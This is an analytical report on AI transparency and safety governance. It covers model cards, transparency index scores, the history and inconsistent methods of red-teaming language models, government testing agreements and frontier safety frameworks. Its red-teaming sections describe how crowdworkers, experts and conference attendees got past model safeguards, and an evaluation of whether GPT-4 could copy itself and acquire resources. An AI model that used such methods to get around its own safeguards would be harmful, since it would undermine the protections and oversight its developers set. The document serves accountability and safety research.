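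In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the safety tests and limitations of each significant new public model. The promise was voluntary and covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The wording left it unclear whether that threshold would move as models improved.

Google went against the expectation on 25 March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks later, but several outside experts said the card had too little detail to judge the model's safety. Google published a longer technical report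 at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments, and Google replied that it had kept them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a card for it. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. In May, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card.

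Each company said that its release fell outside the expectation to publish documentation, and neither argued that documentation was optional. This suggests that the expectation existed by then. But it was easy to avoid, because the developer decided what counted as "experimental" or "frontier", and customers could use both models while the dispute continued.

### Scoring the companies

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) measures disclosure more broadly than any single model card or system card can. It scores developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on, to track whether those developers become more open over time. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100, each with criteria for what counts as sufficient disclosure. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model. Others cover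 the model itself, including its risks, or its use and effects after release. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

| Edition | Companies scored | How the researchers obtained the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, own research on six | 40.7 | 95 |

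In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that researchers approached supplied reports, and scores rose in all three areas (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to the new procedure, which let companies disclose facts for the first time in the report itself. They did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, so some information had apparently gone undisclosed because nobody had asked for it.

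The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Adding less open companies lowers the mean even if no other company's score changes. But scores also fell for six companies that the index had scored the year before: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Anthropic and Mistral had not prepared their own reports, which tends to lower a score. The other four had, so their scores must have fallen because of the rewritten indicators, because they disclosed less, or both.

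Some evidence of reduced openness does not depend on how the researchers set the scale. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-last between 2023 and 2025. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some important developers became less open, though the 17-point drop in the mean exaggerates how much the industry changed.

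Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle of the ranking. They explain that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. Matching one's peers offers similar protection in a negligence case. IBM's 95 points show that much fuller disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies generally scored higher, perhaps because corporate buyers can insist on answers before they sign.

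The index also found that most companies published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored well through ability or because it had memorized the answers.

### Cards in late 2026

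System cards are now very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, of which the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or 60 pages. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' index *Model Cards*. The index covers 28 cards from nine developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China.

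Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how detailed these documents can be. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The card also includes tests of hacking ability and results from the outside evaluator METR. It contains two further findings that a document written purely for show would probably leave out. The model had mixed results on Anthropic's standard safety tests compared with the previous model, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, from "very low" to "low".

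The format of the cards has also become regular. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next card in the series, covers a "usual" training summary and then sections on biology, autonomy, cyber risks, safeguards and the model's own welfare. Mowshowitz has reviewed so many of these cards that he concentrates on what is new in each.

But companies still disclose little about how they make their models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, introduces GPT-5.2's training data with one sentence listing its sources: the public internet, partners, and users and human trainers. Gebru and colleagues wanted much more detail about the data's composition and about consent. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that companies have not published how much calculation they used to train any of the leading models, a quantity known as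 training compute. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, disclose little more about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with a full account of how the developer had chosen and prepared the data.

A long card can also omit a risk that the company regards as important. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers and no section on loss of control. OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness Framework, which it applied in those cards, remained the foundation of its approach. It also said it was confident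 that it complied with SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish transparency reports.

The companies that publish least are not always small. In the 2025 index, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 points each, just below Mistral. xAI has since improved, and Campsie and colleagues describe its card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first extensive documentation for any Grok model. They still found cards hard to compare, because some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and two developers may run the same test with different tools or settings.

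Mitchell's original format still works well for models with a narrow purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a card that gives results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), co-written with Mitchell, reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. Other makers of such classifiers do not publish cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs work better or worse. By publishing its card, OpenAI exposed itself to criticism that its competitors avoided, which gives cautious companies a reason not to publish one.

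### Tighter form, uneven content

The norm of publishing cards has clearly strengthened, but the norm for what they contain has strengthened only in part. More developers now publish cards, the cards are far longer, and developers that don't publish one are criticised. Leading developers also report many more safety tests than anyone did in 2018, sometimes with unfavourable results. But most of them disclose less about training data and computing power than the early proposals asked for, and some disclose less than they used to.

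This division makes commercial sense because publishing safety tests helps a developer look careful, while publishing details of its data and computing power could help competitors or copyright claimants. If that explains the division, more pressure for documentation will mostly produce more pages about testing, unless the pressure is for specific facts. Those pages are only as useful as the tests they describe, and the developer still chooses most of those tests.

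## How did red-teaming become a standard test without a standard method?

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Frontier developers routinely describe it in their system cards, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires much the same thing under the name "adversarial testing". But two companies that say they red-teamed a model may have done very different things. One may have paid strangers to spend half an hour each provoking rude answers, while the other may have given weapons specialists several months with a version that had no safeguards.

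### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that imitated the Soviet Union in planning exercises, while a "blue team" represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. Computer security specialists later borrowed the idea. Their red teams model a particular adversary and map the weaknesses it could exploit. The specialists distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

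A software break-in is usually easy to recognise, because the team either reached the protected files or didn't. When testers attack a language model, it produces text, and people disagree about which texts are harmful. Models are also harder to repair. An engineer can often patch a hole in ordinary software, but a developer may have to retrain a model, and the new training may not cover a slightly different request.

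According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew about red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Anthropic had already tried it on a large scale. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers did not know which of 12 models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection. After each turn, the workers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35 per cent of them successful.

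The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker scored 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the score to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55, so even a simple count of successful attacks depended a good deal on who rated the conversations.

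The choice of testers also affected what they looked for. About 50 of the workers made some 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with different words filled in. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. When a model gave bomb-making instructions, the researchers did not know whether the tester could tell if the instructions would work.

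Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to look for dangers from GPT-4 in their own subjects. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. But the Center could not retrain the model for the task and did not have the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts, who tended to come from English-speaking Western countries, had influenced which risks they found.

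### Governments adopt the word

Officials began using the term "red-teaming" within months of GPT-4's release. The seven companies that promised the White House safety reports in July 2023 also promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models. In August the White House backed a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to attack models from eight companies. They chose from 21 challenges, which included getting a model to produce false claims or reveal a hidden credit card number, and one participant got a model to agree that 9 plus 10 is 21.

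The organisers later reported that participants had succeeded in about 15 per cent of some 17,000 conversations. Participants were trying to cause failures and chose which challenges to attempt, so this figure does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. It does show that people with no special access could get past the safeguards of leading models in under an hour.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Dedicated teams would usually do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws that could range from discriminatory answers to the risk of misuse. As Feffer and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't specify which flaws a team should look for,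 who should be on it, or what should happen to its findings.

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-teaming, and required developers of the largest models to report their results to the government. Until the guidance existed, they were to report whatever tests they had already done on certain severe risks, so they had to report before anyone had agreed on what to report. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. By then developers were describing red-teaming in their system cards without being ordered to.

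### What a red-team claim leaves open

A reader needs answers to at least six questions to learn much from a claim of red-teaming. The answers differed across the three early exercises.

| Question | Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | GPT-4, 2022–23 | DEF CON, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | 324 crowdworkers | More than 50 invited experts | About 2,200 conference attendees |
| With what access? | Chat with 12 models, protected and unprotected | Early versions, and not always the final one | Chat only |
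| For how long? | Short conversations in sets of five | About six months | 50 minutes each |
| Against which harms? | Whatever the worker thought harmful | Dangers in each expert's field | 21 set challenges |
| With what pass mark? | None | None published | None for the models |
| What came out? | The full set of attacks, minus possible personal data | Selected examples | A report the following year |

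The lack of a pass mark matters even when testers find nothing. If a model withstands 100 attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in less than about 3 per cent of similar attempts. After 10,000 attempts without a failure, that limit falls to about 0.03 per cent, which still allows 300 failures in a million attempts. These limits apply to real attacks only if the attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

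Whether a model passes a red-team test can depend on how long the testers have. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined. But the time its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. In a 50-minute session like the one at DEF CON, the first model would probably have failed and the second passed, although the experts defeated the safeguards of both.

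### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, the three in the table and three others on Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Claude 2. Crowdworkers and conference attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the company exercises ran for six or seven months. Most teams had only ordinary access to the model, though some experts received versions without safeguards. Language models carried out the attacks on Gopher. Testers with little time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

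Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a full account of the cost. All six uncovered problems, but no developer withheld its model. Releasing the models would be reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems, but they often described their fixes too vaguely for anyone else to check. An internal team may also be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and an outside team has no power to enforce such a recommendation. Feffer and colleagues could study only exercises with public reports, so they may have missed work that companies did not disclose.

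Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues use the term for red-teaming when it is treated as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries. They do not say that the tests are useless, but they warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". This is close to what Edelman called symbolic compliance.

Their own findings are a good reply. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. For example, Anthropic had previously found, using fixed test questions, that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was surprisingly effective at reducing toxic answers. But the study by Ganguli and colleagues found that models with those instructions resisted human attackers no better than models without them. If Anthropic had relied on the fixed questions alone, it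 would have trusted a safeguard that did very little against people trying to get round it.

Another explanation is that the lack of a fixed method is partly deliberate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on whole products, beyond what safety benchmarks for models can cover. Developers can train their models to do well on a benchmark's fixed set of scored questions, but real attackers won't keep to those questions. Security researchers cited by Feffer and colleagues insist that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people may share less about weaknesses if they think they are being graded.

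These are strong arguments for using red-teaming to find problems, but they also make it less suitable as proof of compliance. A team that finds ten flaws has done useful work even if it misses others. A regulator needs to know whether any flaws remain, and an open-ended search cannot rule them out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the related criticism that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and that red-teaming is only a small part of what safety requires.

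### Attempts at a common method

Companies did not object to a standard. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. When NIST asked for comments on its guidance, even companies experienced in red-teaming wanted more concrete instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, admitted "a lack of clarity on how to define" red-teaming and proposed its own broad definition in 2023.

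NIST's main response was a voluntary guide to generative AI, published in July 2024. It distinguishes red teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mix of the two, or people working with AI, but sets no minimum effort or pass mark. Feffer and colleagues suggest questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what risk is acceptable, whether the team's resources match a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing what it finds. A company that answered them publicly would be much easier to hold to account, though it could still choose easy answers.

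MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It gives a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of harm and grades the answers. Most of the grades depend on how often the model gives unsafe answers compared with a reference built from other models. This allows comparison between products, which red-teaming rarely does, but a model can earn a good grade by doing better than a weak reference. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for managing AI, which covers a company's processes and does not prescribe a way to red-team. ISO has since begun work on a specification for red-teaming.

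### Governments as testers

Governments have also begun testing models, usually by agreement with the developers. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. They gave a small unit of NIST access to major models before and after release. Late that year, the unit and its British counterpart published reports on their joint tests of one model from each company. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency.

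The American unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. Few outside evaluators can get such access. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and officials from across government can take part.

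White House interest had grown after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the administration briefly considered requiring powerful models to be "proven safe" before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which explicitly rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

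Under the order, officials build a classified benchmark to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order never mentions red-teaming, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a much narrower subject than the flaws covered by Biden's definition of red-teaming. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short.

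The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the starting date or the general method. For developers and evaluators outside the talks, a secret standard is at least as hard to copy as a vague one.

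The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have the secure facilities and staff. This would help with technical errors, but the public would still have to take the results on trust.

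CAISI's independence has also come into doubt. In October 2026, after the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of its senior officials were about to leave for the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre probably has more experience testing unreleased models than almost any other outside body, but companies and evaluators cannot adopt methods it does not publish.

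## How did frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to a dozen?

Red-teaming can reveal what a model is able to do, but the developer still has to decide how to respond. Companies write frontier safety frameworks to settle part of that decision in advance, by committing to certain safeguards if tests find certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, although no law yet required it.

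### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat (quoted in METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same person could have done using the tools available in 2021.

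OpenAI's staff first test the model. They try to draw out everything it can do, because a determined user may get an answer to a question the model refused by asking it differently. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether the model has reached the level.

If it has, OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing the model and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, those safeguards should make the model resist attempts to get round its refusals, allow OpenAI to detect harmful use, and limit some kinds of access to vetted users. Staff describe the planned measures in a Safeguards Report, and the Advisory Group recommends what to do next.

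OpenAI's leadership decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The "Critical" level, above "High", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its safeguards are good enough.

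The procedure is fairly clear, but even someone who had seen the test results would struggle to predict the outcome. OpenAI does not specify how much assistance is "meaningful" or how small the remaining risk must be, and it calls its safeguards at the High level "potential."

Thresholds seem to affect what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international panel of experts, states that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025. Some had received early warnings from their tests, and others could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

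### From Anthropic to Seoul

The evaluator METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, on 19 September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Less than six weeks later, on 27 October, the British government recommended "responsible capability scaling" in a list of emerging safety processes published days before the first international AI safety summit. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

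Later that May, Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured severe risks, when such risks would be "deemed intolerable", and how the company would stay below that point. A company that could not do this would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

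The commitments let companies choose their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with advice from governments and others "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep its promise to publish by announcing thresholds that its models were unlikely to reach for years.

The signatories also had different dangers in mind. In the same press release, METR's head, Beth Barnes, welcomed agreement on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, praised the industry's growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias. Cohere's framework later concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. It explicitly excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because Cohere considered research on these risks too immature.

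*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the commitments close to the best possible. But it complained that people noticed which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. If that was right, a company could get most of the credit just by publishing any framework.

### The rush before Paris, and the companies that stayed out

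In August 2024 METR compared three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's March 2025 edition lists twelve, including one from xAI marked as a draft. The other newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in a November update that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year. Most of the growth therefore came within a few weeks of the Paris summit in February.

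The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, although 20 companies had signed the commitments by then. The UK government added the last signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Of the four late signatories, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

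METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists four more companies that had signed but published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. Two others had partly followed through. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Little had changed among the best-known absentees by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and advised Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires providers of the most capable models to give the Commission's AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

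None of the twelve companies is Chinese, although three Chinese companies signed the commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed nor published a framework. Separately, 17 Chinese developers made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute describes the Chinese companies it rates as deferring to government regulation, which suggests that they look to the Chinese government for their standard more than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

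### Who helped the idea travel

The summit deadline best explains the timing. Governments had publicly asked for a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could check who had delivered. This pressure worked much like the coercion in DiMaggio and Powell's theory. But the deadline does not explain why the documents were so similar.

METR made the frameworks easy to imitate. It indexed them and compared them element by element, quoting the relevant passages side by side, so a company writing its first framework could see how rivals had handled each point. METR also offers to help developers and provides drafts for them to adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), one of these drafts, is in the public domain, so a company can copy it without asking permission.

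METR's draft template draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison of company frameworks. Through that comparison, early company practices can enter the template and then other companies' frameworks. METR warns that its drafts are only illustrations and that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it. A compliance department in a hurry may still treat a template as the definition of an adequate framework.

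The Frontier Model Forum did similar work from inside the industry. In November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline, it published a brief on the components of a safety framework. Members can also share information privately through the Forum. Stelling and colleagues note that Amazon uses it to exchange information on threats and countermeasures, and that Anthropic promised to tell bodies such as the Forum about potential weapons-related capabilities.

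Staff who moved between developers may have brought the idea with them, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect. This is plausible in a small field but much harder to document than the deadline or the templates.

### The nine common elements

METR identified nine elements shared by the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then looked for them in the later ones. Its counts therefore measure how closely the later frameworks resemble those three.

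| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
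| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The three universal elements are also the easiest to promise in general terms. Almost any company can say that it will use safeguards, oversee its own work and revise its policy. The elements companies omitted most often are more demanding, because thorough tests are more likely to find a problem and a company that halts can lose its lead.

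Companies may also mean different things by the same element. Several frameworks have a risk level called "High". Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at that level, OpenAI's allows release with safeguards, and Microsoft's requires further review and mitigation. So readers learn very little from a developer's statement that its model is "High risk" unless they know what that developer's framework requires.

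The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios. If a competitor has already released a model that can guide a novice in creating a known pathogen, a second model that gives equally good guidance would reach OpenAI's threshold. It might not reach Meta's, because the novice could use the competitor's model.

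### How deep the agreement goes

METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how strong it was. Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much each framework commits its company to. They scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines the most risk it will accept. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard, with five steps in between, and wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

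The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They published a score, with their reasons, for each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all.

The next table sets their overall scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework has.

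| Company | METR's elements | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The elements are related to the scores, since no framework that lacks one scores above the median of 18 per cent. But the six frameworks with all nine range from 18 to 34 per cent. The companies agreed much more on which elements to include than on what to promise under each.

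No company states how probable a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, though OpenAI and xAI specify how large a harm must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, or promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

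### The peer ceiling

Low scores might only mean that the criteria are impossible to meet. To check this, Stelling and colleagues calculated what they call the peer ceiling, the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion.

For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, and OpenAI scored 0. Anthropic scored 10 per cent for its advisory committee, and OpenAI scored 90. If the two criteria had equal weight, Anthropic would average 42.5 per cent and OpenAI 45. A company that copied Anthropic's executive role and OpenAI's committee would average 82.5 per cent.

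A company's overall score is the sum of *w* × *s* over all 65 criteria, where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is the company's score on it. The peer ceiling is the same sum, but with *s* as the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It comes to 54 per cent, which is three times the median score and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
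|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where good provisions exist but rarely appear together in one framework. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI and Naver have board oversight, and Microsoft commits to internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, so AI companies could adopt them without new research. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is adopting known practices, while in risk analysis it is developing good methods, which may not exist yet.

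Companies copied the outlines of each other's frameworks but not the committees and officers who could obstruct a release. Kalev and colleagues' study of American workplaces found that committees and responsible staff were among the most effective measures.

The 54 per cent figure probably somewhat overestimates what one company could manage. Scoring required judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores for each criterion tends to pick out the most generous ones. Provisions that suit one company may also not suit another. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies the researchers treated as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from any threshold can promise a great deal while giving up little.

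Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and shares several authors with their study. The framework criticises AI companies for writing safety policies that barely refer to established work on risk management. The criticism is fair, but scores based on these criteria partly measure whether companies used methods they had not set out to follow. Nuclear engineers also had decades of operating experience from which to estimate failure rates. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational for this reason.

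A more basic limit is that Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a threshold can score well even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. *AI Lab Watch*, a scorecard that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and their published reasons let readers check G42's scores, but an outside scorer would have been better.

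These problems affect the exact figures and the ranking more than the main finding. A median of 18 per cent is hard to interpret, even generously, as detailed agreement. However, the scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which dropped a promise to pause unilaterally.

### The case for flexible frameworks

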